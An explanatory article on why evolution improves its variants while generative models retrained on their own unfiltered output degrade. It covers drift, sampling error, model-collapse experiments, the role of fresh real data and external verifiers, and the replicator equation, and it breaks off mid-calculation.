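# Selection by an external signal: why evolution improves its variants while models retrained on their own output degrade

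## What do evolution and recursive training share, and where are they said to differ?

Evolution by natural selection changes a population over generations because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. In recursive training, developers train a new machine learning model on data that includes the output of an earlier one. Both processes build each generation from the one before, but evolution produced the vertebrate eye, while models repeatedly retrained on their own unfiltered output tend to lose rare content, variety or accuracy. Researchers call this decline model collapse, though they disagree about its exact definition.

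One proposed explanation for the difference is that evolution filters variants by survival and reproduction in a world the lineage did not make, while a model that only resamples its own output has no such filter. Judging this explanation requires some population genetics, a basic understanding of generative models, and a careful definition of "external".

### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

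The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces in two versions. In the 1978 version, individuals within a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals because the differences are partly heritable, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Those with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often, and leave long-legged young. One round of selection changes leg length a little, but a great many rounds, acting on one trait after another, can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

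Biologists use "natural selection" for that whole cycle and also, more narrowly, for the unequal reproduction alone. The narrow sense is more useful for a comparison with machine learning because it separates the effect of selection from the effect of copying. In that sense, selection is a systematic change in the frequencies of variants because some survive or multiply more than others. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next generation; the actual number also depends on chance. The counterpart of fitness in a training loop is the weight that a filter gives to an output. This weight is zero if the filter discards the output and higher if the output enters the next training set several times.

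Choosing among things is natural selection only if they belong to reproducing lineages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of a kindergarten class selecting among coloured candies, which do not. Similarly, when a chatbot drafts ten answers and shows its user the best one, the choice has no effect on the next generation of models unless developers train a successor on the chosen answer.

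Frequencies can also change without any preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recommends picturing a blindfolded person drawing from an urn of coloured balls. A large handful will contain the colours in roughly the urn's proportions, but a small one may not. If the urn is refilled with copies of the balls drawn and the process is repeated, the proportions change randomly, and a colour missing from one draw never returns unless someone adds it from elsewhere. This random change in the frequencies of variants is called drift, and it happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last. Drift is faster in small populations, and if nothing counteracts it, it continues until only one variant, determined by chance, remains.

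The philosophers John Beatty and Roberta Millstein distinguish drift from selection by the kind of sampling involved. Drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which the heritable differences between variants have no causal bearing on which of them reproduce. Selection is discriminate sampling, in which those differences do affect which variants reproduce. Millstein adds that both terms should name processes rather than outcomes, so a selection process in which the fitter variant happens to lose is still a selection process. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes a rival camp that sees drift and selection as two aspects of a single process. The comparison with recursive training can hold on either view, since it depends only on whether anything about a variant affects how often it gets copied.

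### How a model becomes its own ancestor

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs and a procedure for sampling from it. The simplest kind for text is an n-gram model, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses because every probability in it can be inspected. A trigram model, for example, is fitted by counting how often each word follows each pair of words in the training text. It then generates text one word at a time. To continue "Sherlock Holmes", it picks at random from the words that followed that pair in the training text, in proportion to their counts.

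A large language model replaces the table of counts with a neural network, but its interface to the world is much the same. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, that comes to

$$P(abc) = P(a)\cdot P(b \mid a)\cdot P(c \mid ab)$$

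where the bar means "given". In standard pre-training, developers adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the tokens that really occur in the training text receive high probability.

Recursive training uses text sampled from one model to train the next. Riis describes the loop in four steps: fit the model to the current body of text, keep a fraction $1-\alpha$ of that text, generate enough new text from the model to replace the rest, and join the two. The loop then repeats with the combined text. When $\alpha = 1$, the model's output replaces all of the previous text.

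Riis treats the words in this loop as alleles (alternative versions of a gene) and the corpus as the gene pool. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) draws the correspondence for any discrete piece of knowledge a model might hold. In this analogy, the population is the sample on which the child model trains, and the individuals are the training examples. If the child model adopts the frequencies in that sample, the resampling step is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard population-genetics model of reproduction without selection. Real networks copy the frequencies less accurately and add their own biases.

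How good could the copying get? Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out the ideal case, with unlimited samples and a successor able to represent any distribution. Call the parent's distribution $Q$ and the child's $R$. The child's average loss on the parent's output is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{1}{R(x)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) + H(Q)$$

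The entropy $H(Q)$ depends only on the parent, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the child is from the parent. It is never negative and is zero when $R = Q$, so the best child is an exact copy of the parent. Training on a finite sample moves the child away from the parent, but nothing in the sampling makes that change an improvement.

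### The claim and its ancestry

Evolution and recursive training both produce generation $t+1$ from generation $t$. In unfiltered retraining, the expected number of copies of an output depends only on how often the current model produces it. In evolution, the number of copies of a variant also depends on how well the variant does in its environment, by a criterion that the copies do not determine.

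That is two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is that filtering makes the difference, and the second is that the filter has to be external. A model that discards its low-confidence answers has a filter, but not an external one, because it relies on the model's own confidence.

The general idea is much older than language models. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by "blind variation and selective retention". "Blind" means that the trials are generated without foreknowledge of which will succeed. *Without Miracles* quotes his boldest version, which makes such a process fundamental to "all increases in the fit of system to environment". It also quotes a comment that this is not true by definition. One can imagine a world in which knowledge grows through prayer, and a long philosophical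 tradition holds that people simply absorb it through the senses. Campbell's thesis could therefore turn out to be false, which counts in its favor. It gave rise to evolutionary epistemology, a field that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, treats both trial-and-error learning and the history of scientific theories as selection processes.

Campbell also recognised that selection can be internal. The Principia Cybernetica Web lists among his basic ideas the "vicarious selector", which is knowledge retained from earlier trials that screens new trials before the environment does. An animal that remembers which berries made it ill can reject them without eating them again. Campbell's account therefore allows an internal judge, provided that its standards came from earlier contact with the world. Whether a language model's own judgement can play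 this part is harder to determine than whether that judgement is internal to the model.

Three papers from 2026 apply this line of thought to models trained on model output. Gilestro's version is the bluntest. In biology fitness comes from outside the organism, and "no lineage votes on the criterion". A population of models has no such guarantee, because whoever runs it writes the criterion, and selection will improve whatever the criterion happens to measure. (The comparison of collapse with drift predates the paper, and Gilestro credits several earlier groups with it, one of them from before deep learning.)

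Riis distinguishes two ways of publishing text that later models will learn from. In descriptive publication, agents release what they wrote without applying any standard of quality, however long they deliberated. In normative publication, they score, filter or verify the text first.

Zenil and colleagues ask whether AI systems can improve themselves without limit. They object that a self-training loop produces many candidates but has no criterion for choosing among them. Someone may reweight the training data to favour good examples, and the model will then learn the reweighted distribution. But the training loss did not determine those weights, so the improvement is due at least partly to whatever did.

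### What "external" has to mean

An external signal is a criterion for keeping or rejecting outputs, where the model being trained does not determine which outputs meet it. The verifier applies the criterion, and can be a proof checker, a set of unit tests, a reference answer, the rules of a game, a human reader or another model.

It helps to ask separately about four parts of a training loop, each of which may come from inside or outside:

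- The candidates are the outputs or variants that compete for a place in the next generation.
- The problems or opponents are whatever the candidates have to deal with.
- The criterion is the rule that defines success.
- The verdict is the application of that rule to a particular candidate.

Most confusion about "self-generated" data comes from failing to distinguish these. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go entirely on games against itself, is an obvious example. Majority voting, in which developers sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct, is a less obvious one.

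| Process | Candidates | Problems or opponents | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered retraining | Inside: the model's samples | None, or prompts from outside | None | None: everything stays |
| Verifier filtering | Inside: the model's samples | Usually outside: a set of problems | Outside: tests, proof rules or known answers | Outside: the verifier |
| AlphaGo Zero | Inside: the program's own moves | Inside: a copy of the program | Outside: the rules of Go | Outside: the rules score the finished game |
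| Majority voting | Inside: the model's answers | Usually outside: a set of questions | Outside: developers choose the voting rule | Inside: the model's answers are the votes |
| Natural selection | Inside: offspring of the lineage | Mostly outside: climate, food, predators, rivals | Outside: survival and reproduction, which nobody chose | Outside, if the environment is independent of the lineage |

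Majority voting is the reason for separating the criterion from the verdict. Developers fix the voting rule in advance, but the winning answer can change when the model's answers change. A rough test is to hold one output fixed, change the model's parameters, and see whether the verdict on that output can change. It can under a majority vote but not under a unit test.

The test gives less clear results in other cases. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game regardless of the program's evaluation, but whether a given move leads to a win depends on the opponent's replies, and in self-play the opponent is the program itself. Organisms also change the environments that select them, so the last cell of the table includes an "if".

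Externality can also come in degrees. Gilestro simulates a population of 60 agents and scores each one by

$$g \cdot \text{true fitness} + (1-g)\cdot \text{conformity}$$

where conformity is agreement with the rest of the population. At $g = 1$ the score is wholly external. At $g = 0$ the population marks its own work, which puts it in the same position as a model trained on its majority answers.

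An external signal need not come from a human, or even from outside a formal system. Riis stresses that a normative criterion "need not be external", and gives deductive validity as the example: a mathematician deriving theorems from axioms consults nothing beyond the axioms. This apparent counterexample to the claim is mostly a difference in vocabulary. Validity is internal to the formal system but still external to the model, since a proof checker will reject a bad proof however confident its author was.

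An external signal may also be wrong. A weak test suite passes broken programs, and a grader may score long answers above good ones. Verifier bias is the systematic gap between what a verifier accepts and what is correct, and training will push the model toward outputs the verifier accepts even when they are wrong.

Finally, an external signal can be confused with real data, which come from the original source rather than from a model in the loop. Gilestro argues that verified real data both restore variety lost to drift and supply the environment that does the selecting, and that discussions of collapse tend to treat these two roles as one. In genetic terms, the first role is immigration. For example, a village that receives newcomers each year keeps its rare surnames without anyone judging which are best.

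### Three kinds of loop

Zenil and colleagues classify recursive systems by where correction enters. In a closed distributional loop, the current model generates the examples and its successor is trained chiefly to match them. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a rule set, an environment, a measurement or a verifier determines what counts as success. Examples include Go self-play, a theorem prover that generates both its conjectures and its proofs but relies on a proof checker that can reject the proofs, and a program that rewrites its own code and keeps the rewrites that run faster.

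In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or an equation, derives predictions that were not in its data, and checks them. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, it might propose the rule "successive even numbers", which predicts 10. Infinitely many other rules fit the same four numbers but continue differently, so the system needs another observation to tell them apart.

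All three loops can run on the same neural network. Zenil and colleagues therefore focus on what they call endogenisation, the degree to which the training targets, the evaluators and the evidence all come from the same family of models, rather than on autonomy in the sense of needing no human labour. Human-written material can shrink to almost nothing without closing the loop, and even a large amount of it may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents.

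They also ran a small experiment on the contrast. For each of 48 hidden rules, a learner started with the first eight bits of a string the rule had produced, then gathered more evidence over 14 cycles. When the learner supplied the new bits from its own current best guess, its accuracy on the true continuation ended at 0.538, little better than chance, and it recovered 2.1% of the rules. When the hidden rule supplied bits at randomly chosen positions, accuracy reached 0.990 and recovery 87.5%. Choosing the most informative positions raised both to 100%. In every condition the learner agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so its internal consistency could not show whether it was learning anything.

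The experiment is good evidence that self-agreement does not measure progress, but weaker evidence that selection itself helps. The "verifier", as Zenil and colleagues call it, supplies true bits. These eliminate wrong rules, but they are also new real data, so the design does not separate the benefit of the verifier's judgment from the benefit of new information.

They also acknowledge a harder case for their framework. The rules of Go stay fixed while the player improves, but a system meant to improve across many domains would eventually have to improve its evaluators too. Each evaluator it rebuilds for itself brings another external part of the loop inside the system.

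## What happens when a model is retrained on its own unfiltered output?

In the ideal case, with unlimited samples and no limit on what the child can represent, the child is an exact copy of its parent. If the parent gives a wrong answer to some question 30% of the time, so does the child. Riis proves that when a learner cannot represent everything, training brings it to the next-token probabilities closest to the parent's that it can represent, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

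Riis also describes every distribution that an n-gram model reproduces exactly, given an infinitely large corpus. For a trigram model over two symbols, these distributions form a four-dimensional solid with six corners. Each corner is a single sequence that repeats forever, and any mixture of the corners is just as stable. The same holds for a realistic vocabulary, which gives vastly more corners. A model of good prose and a model of nonsense can both reproduce themselves perfectly, and the retraining loop has no tendency to turn nonsense into prose.

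### Sampling error accumulates

Real training sets are finite, and this is where drift comes in. Suppose the parent produces some form (a word, a fact, a style of answer) with probability $p$. Developers draw $n$ outputs, $K$ of which contain the form, and the child adopts the observed frequency $p' = K/n$. Since $K$ has a binomial distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

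The expected frequency stays at $p$, but the variance accumulates over the generations. The grandchild trains on samples drawn at frequency $p'$, so it inherits the child's error and adds its own. This is the Wright–Fisher process. By Riis's Theorem 1, replacing only a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus multiplies each generation's variance by $\alpha^2$ and does not change the expectation.

Rare forms are the most likely to be lost, because the chance that none of the $n$ outputs contains a form of frequency $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. Take $n = 100$ and an item with a frequency of 1%. The sample contains one copy on average, but it contains none with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, exactly one with probability 0.37, and two or more with probability 0.26. Samples with extra copies offset those with none, so the expected frequency is still 1%. But a doubled frequency can fall back in the next generation,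 while a child that exactly copies a sample without the item will never produce it. In line with this, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) finds that tracking exact counts captures behaviour in the tail that a smooth Gaussian approximation misses. A bigger sample only shifts the risk to rarer items, since for any large $n$ the sample misses an item of frequency $1/n$ about 37% of the time.

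Eventually, the model produces only one item. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) explain why in *Lost in Retraining*. Each item's share of the output is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A bounded martingale must converge, and this one can converge only where sampling has no randomness left, which means that every output is the same. Because the expected share stays constant, an item that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of being the survivor and a 99% chance of disappearing.

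The overall loss of variety has a simple formula. Let $V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that two outputs drawn at random from a model are different. Draw two outputs from the child. With probability $1/n$ both trace back to the same training example, so they match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability $V$. The expected diversity after $t$ generations is therefore

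$$\mathbb{E}[V_t] = V_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With $n = 100$ examples per generation, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. With a million, the same loss takes almost 700,000 generations. Drift can therefore explain why things that were already rare disappear from a large training set, but it can hardly explain why a model loses most of its variety in ten rounds.

In text, combinations of words often disappear before individual words do. Riis fitted a trigram model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and regenerated 120,000 tokens per generation for ten generations. Rare two-word contexts vanished, so the generator fell back on shorter ones. The sentences became more generic, although the words survived. Riis presents this run as an illustration of the theorem, not as independent evidence.

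### What the experiments found

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its mean perplexity from 115 to 34. (A perplexity of 34 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.) They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate another 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations. They repeated each experiment five times.

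When the later training sets contained no original text, the models still learned part of the task but lost some performance ("from 20 to 28 perplexity points", according to the paper). When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. That second run lasted ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

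More and more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, as one would expect if rare content were disappearing. But a long tail of sequences also appeared that the original model would never have produced. Given a prompt about who designed medieval church towers, the model before any recursive training continued with Perpendicular Revival architecture, while the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Pure drift cannot produce new sequences like these, because it only changes the frequencies of things that already exist.

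Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The prompts always came from the original articles, so even the run without original training data still used some real text. The models also wrote by beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This is a kind of selection by the model's own probabilities. To test whether the resulting repetition caused the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the runs without the penalty, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

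*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) provided the other founding result. It found that generative models repeatedly trained on their own output degrade unless they keep receiving fresh real data, and named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder.

Gilestro later ran the loop on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate new ones, using a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the network was trained only on its own output, that output fell from thirty modes (distinct clusters of images) to one within fifteen generations. It kept all thirty when about 10% of the training data in each generation was real.

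### Why networks are not exact copiers

Gilestro compared several trained networks with an exact calculation of the effect of drift alone and found that they deviated from it in opposite directions. Networks that generate sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items that were not in their training sets. They collapsed more slowly than the calculation predicted, but they also preserved spurious variants. The image autoencoder sharpened the distribution by concentrating probability on its most common modes, and it collapsed faster than predicted. Adding one adjustable number to the copying step reproduced either behaviour, with a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening.

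Sharpening systematically changes the frequencies of variants by copying common ones more than their share, so a loop with no deliberate filter can still contain selection. The criterion is whatever the model already does most. This selection speeds up the decline, which is some evidence that selection alone is not enough to produce adaptation and that the source of the criterion matters.

Smoothing makes the damage harder to see. A network that spreads a little probability everywhere appears to retain every mode, even if the proportions are badly wrong. Gilestro therefore measures collapse in these networks by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which grows when the model assigns little probability to outcomes that are likely under that distribution. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) also reports that the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure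 of their spread, fell well before the usual validation metrics showed any harm.

Errors that all point the same way also accumulate faster than random ones. Sampling error moves an estimate by roughly $1/\sqrt{n_t}$ in generation $t$, where $n_t$ is the number of samples. Random steps partly cancel, so their squares add up, and $\sum_t 1/n_t$ stays finite if the sample grows somewhat faster than in proportion to $t$. If every step has the same direction, the steps themselves add up, and $\sum_t 1/\sqrt{n_t}$ stays finite only if the sample grows faster than $t^2$. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds the same $t^2$ threshold in an example where each generation adds a bias proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_t}$, always in the same direction.

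Some systematic errors would remain even with unlimited samples. One example is truncation error in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that this error, which comes from cutting the diffusion process short, is enough by itself to move each generation further from the source.

Theorists often use bell curves as a test case because a mean and a variance describe the whole model. Suppose each generation estimates both from $n$ samples of the previous one. The new variance equals the old one times a random factor that averages 1, yet the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov and colleagues proved and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also shows. This happens because the factors multiply. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but together they leave 0.75 of the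 original variance. In a typical run, the variance falls by a fraction of about $1/n$ per generation, much like the diversity of a discrete model.

Meanwhile, the estimated mean drifts. Shumailov and colleagues show that the expected squared distance from the source grows without limit. This happens because of rare runs whose variance grows very large before it collapses. Most runs end as a narrow spike at some finite distance from the true mean.

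Researchers have disagreed about which of these effects does more harm. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes that they contribute equally to the total loss of information. A model that has to estimate its variance, as practical models do, degrades twice as fast as an idealised one that knows it. The paper also proves that no other estimator can fundamentally slow this degradation, so preventing the loss requires outside intervention.

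### Could fresh data be enough?

None of this yet shows that the models degrade for lack of selection. They may instead degrade because they are no longer trained on the original data, in which case keeping old data or adding new data would fix the problem without anyone judging the outputs. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation.

All the loops above discard most or all of the previous training set. An alternative is to keep all the data and add each model's output to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that accumulating data this way keeps the error bounded. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) also found, in three settings including language model fine-tuning, that replacing the data led to collapse, while accumulating it kept the loss on real test data at a reasonable level. The paper also tested a compromise in which each model trains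 on a fixed-size random subset of all the data so far, so that the computation needed doesn't grow with the dataset. Test performance then degraded slowly.

Accumulation limits degradation because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. If all batches are the same size, batch $t$ makes up about $1/t$ of the data when it arrives. Its sampling error has that weight in the pooled estimate, so it adds variance proportional to $1/t^2$. The sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, so the total added variance is also finite.

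Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculate how large the error can get for a Gaussian. If the process starts with a batch of real samples and adds only synthetic ones, the mean squared error of the estimated mean never falls below its starting value and never exceeds twice that value. In their simulation, which started with 20 real samples and added 10 synthetic ones in each round, the error rose by 74% and stayed there.

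This guarantee depends on statistical assumptions about the model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, models fitted by maximum likelihood (the usual method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable) avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases where those assumptions fail and the model collapses arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stays in the training set.

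#### How much real data does it take?

Gilestro works out how much immigration a lineage needs by adding $m$ examples from the source to the $n$ that each child inherits in the Wright–Fisher loop. Diversity then settles at a constant level. When the real examples are a small minority, that level is about

$$V^* \cdot \frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where $V^*$ is the diversity of the source. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%. The surprising part is that $n$ has disappeared, so ten real examples do as much for a training set of two million as for one of two hundred.

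Tracing two outputs back through the generations shows why. In each generation, the chance that they go back to the same training example is about $1/n$, and the chance that one of them goes back to a real example is about $2m/n$. A larger $n$ makes both events rarer by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which happens first. The real example comes first with probability $2m/(2m+1)$. Conservation biologists call this result the rule of one migrant per generation.

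The rule applies to aggregate diversity and protects any particular rare item much less. A batch of $m$ real examples includes an item of frequency $p$ with probability of about $1 - e^{-mp}$. Even with ten thousand real examples per generation, an item that occurs once in ten thousand examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in each generation. Covering the right subject helps more than adding real data. When Gilestro divided a thousand items among ten topics and used all the real data on one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount of real data covered all ten topics.

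Trained networks needed more real data than the exact model did. The image autoencoder required about 10%, where the theory gave 5%, and Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening. Immigration also can't bring lost items back if developers adopt a collapsed model's output as their new reference for what counts as real, no matter how much of this "real" data they add.

The best-known recent result on this subject concerns a single data point. *Lost in Retraining*, which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author, deals with exponential families, a class of simple models that includes Gaussian and Poisson distributions. Jangjoo and colleagues show that if each round trains only on the model's own samples by maximum likelihood, the model always collapses. Adding one real example per round can prevent this, however many synthetic examples accompany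 it. They derive how often the model visits each parameter setting $\theta$ in the long run:

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

Here $q$ is the source and $m$ is the number of real examples per round. The number of synthetic examples does not appear, so this is again a count rule, though derived quite differently. A simulation of ten independent two-valued variables confirmed it over ten million rounds, each with 50 synthetic examples and one real one.

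Preventing collapse is a weak achievement when $m = 1$, however, because the model keeps moving around in a wide region. A setting one unit of divergence away from the source still has $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the density of a setting that matches it. Ten real examples per round would reduce this to about two parts in a billion. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the preprint, the outcome depends on the model, the source and any prior assumptions built into the training. King's also mentions supporting evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but nobody has shown that one real document per generation would prevent collapse in a large language model.

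#### May the real share shrink to zero?

Zenil and colleagues consider what happens when the real share of the data, $r_t$, changes over time. In their model each generation is a mixture of the source $P$ and the current model:

$$Q_{t+1} = r_t P + (1 - r_t)\,Q_t$$

Subtracting $P$ from both sides and repeating gives

$$Q_t - P = (Q_0 - P)\prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1 - r_s)$$

The original discrepancy disappears if the shares add up to infinity, which can happen even if they shrink to zero. With $r_t = 1/(t+2)$, for example, the product after $t$ rounds is $1/(t+1)$, so the model still converges to the source. With $r_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, the shares add up to a finite number and half the discrepancy remains forever.

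This calculation leaves out sampling error. For that error to vanish too, Zenil and colleagues require the expected number of real examples in generation $t$, $n_t r_t$, to grow without limit. The ICML paper proves that gradually reducing the real share inevitably fails in the long run, and that a constant share does better for the same total amount of real data. The two results are compatible if the ICML proof assumes that each generation trains on a fixed number of examples, because real examples then become ever scarcer while the sampling error in each generation stays as large as before.

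When old data accumulates, real data has to keep arriving faster because each new batch has a weight of only about $1/t$. A real share of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in each batch is too little, but Turgeman and Tirer show that a share that falls like $1/\ln t$ is enough. Any constant share also works, even if nobody can tell the real samples from the synthetic ones.

It may work extremely slowly, though. If at least half of each new batch is synthetic, the synthetic data reduces the rate of learning itself. With 10% real data, halving the error in the estimated mean takes 32 times as much data. With 1%, it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much, which is impossible in practice. Turgeman and Tirer also calculate how much a perfect detector of synthetic samples would help. In a pool of a million samples, of which 5 to 10% are real, an estimate from the whole pool is about as accurate as one from a thousandth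 of the real samples alone. Developers who could identify the model's own output would do better to delete it in this case.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern in a diffusion model trained on small photographs. When the training data included any new real images, image quality stayed above its starting level in every round, and a larger share of real images meant better quality. Without new real images, quality never improved, but the damage remained bounded. When the real share was small, the improvement stopped after a while. The Gaussian theory does not predict this, and they suspect it is due to their simple model and training method.

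### What counts as collapse

Optimists and pessimists in this literature disagree partly because they define collapse differently. For Shumailov and colleagues, collapse begins when a model starts losing information about the tails of the distribution (early collapse) and ends with a model that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance (late collapse). *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), by He, Xu and Cheng, defines a model as collapsed if its estimates fail to converge to the truth however large the samples are. Kazdan and colleagues look at whether the loss on real test data stays bounded.

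The idealised models above give four combinations:

| Loop | Variety | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation replaces the last | Falls to nothing | Never closes |
| Old data stays, with no new real data | Falls somewhat, then levels off | Levels off above zero |
| Each generation replaces the last, plus a fixed number of real examples | Levels off below the source's | Keeps fluctuating |
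| Old data stays, plus a constant share of new real data | Returns to the source's | Shrinks to zero, perhaps very slowly |

Researchers agree on the mathematics of accumulation without new real data but disagree about whether it counts as collapse. It does by the standard of He, Xu and Cheng, because the estimate never reaches the truth, but it is a success by the standard of Kazdan and colleagues, because the error stops growing.

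A model retrained on its own output can even keep its variety while losing all information about its original data. Jangjoo and colleagues find that regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values) can prevent collapse without real data, but the long-run distribution of the parameters then depends only on the penalty. This is compatible with the ICML paper's claim that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention, because that claim is about retaining information rather than retaining some variety.

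These definitions all measure how well a model preserves something it was given. None of them is quite right for a comparison with evolution, because a lineage that preserved its ancestors' traits perfectly would not have adapted.

### Why fresh data does not carry a model beyond its source

The competing explanation is therefore right about the decline. Real data can halt it without any selection among the model's outputs, so a filter is not the only way to prevent collapse. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, finds that the long-run behaviour changes when an external source contributes even a small share of the samples.

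By the equation of Zenil and colleagues, fresh data can bring the model closer to $P$ but not past it. The discrepancy $Q_t - P$ shrinks without changing direction, so the model approaches $P$ along a straight line. For example, a model that learns chess from enough games by club players will play like a club player and blunder as often as they do. More games from the same clubs will make it a more faithful imitation. Turgeman and Tirer's photographs improved in this way because the first model had seen too few real images to imitate them well.

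Human writing can improve on its own as people discover things and write them down, and a model trained on the new writing will learn what they discovered. Retraining the model on its own output adds nothing to this progress, which would be just as fast without it.

Fresh data can also come from other models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) finds that a model can benefit from another model's output if it contains things that are new to the first, although the exchange risks making the models more alike. This is still immigration, and it stops supplying anything new once each population has copied everything from the other.

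*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies generations of simple networks that learn a language from one another, and predicts that the data can settle into a structured form instead of decaying. This structure arises without selection from the way the networks learn, much as regularisation determined the end state for Jangjoo and colleagues. A learner's built-in tendencies can thus impose order on the data, which may be useful if the task happens to reward that kind of order, but they operate in the same way whether or not it does. The model also assumes linear networks, and its authors call for extensions to nonlinear ones.

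An island population that receives migrants from the mainland every generation keeps its genetic variety and stays similar to the mainland population, but migration alone will never make the islanders better suited to the island than the mainlanders are.

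## What does selection add to copying?

If some islanders leave more surviving offspring than others because of a heritable trait, the island population can become better suited to the island than the mainlanders are. This doesn't require newcomers, because selection changes how many copies each existing variant leaves.

Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of variant $x$ and $w(x)$ its fitness. After one round of selection, its expected frequency is

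$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)$$

This is the replicator equation. A variant gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below. If all variants are equally fit, the fraction $w(x)/\bar w$ is 1 and the equation describes copying without selection.

In rejection sampling, developers draw many outputs and keep those that pass a test, so the fitness $w$ is 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. The mean fitness $\bar w$ is the fraction $a$ that passes. Each accepted output becomes $1/a$ times as common in the next training set, and the accepted outputs keep their relative proportions.

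Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has the same form:

$$P(h \mid e) = P(h)\,\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e)}$$

The belief before the evidence corresponds to $p$, the belief after it to $p'$, and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to fitness. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, accepts this correspondence but sees in it "little more than a match of labels". *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) replies that Frank's own selection equation is clearly an instance of Bayes' theorem. The algebra is identical, but evidence improves a belief only if it depends on whether the belief is true, whereas fitness can depend on anything.

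### One model under three signals

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its successor trains on a sample of these answers and learns to reproduce that sample exactly. With no filter, the expected share of correct answers stays at 20%, although drift moves it up or down in any particular run.

Adding an external verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9 each round. The odds start at 1 to 4, then become 9 to 4, or 69%, after one round and 81 to 4, or 95%, after two. The 69% is also the Bayesian probability that an answer is correct given that the verifier accepted it. These results depend only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a stricter verifier that accepted 9% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones would produce the same odds but need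 ten times as many samples.

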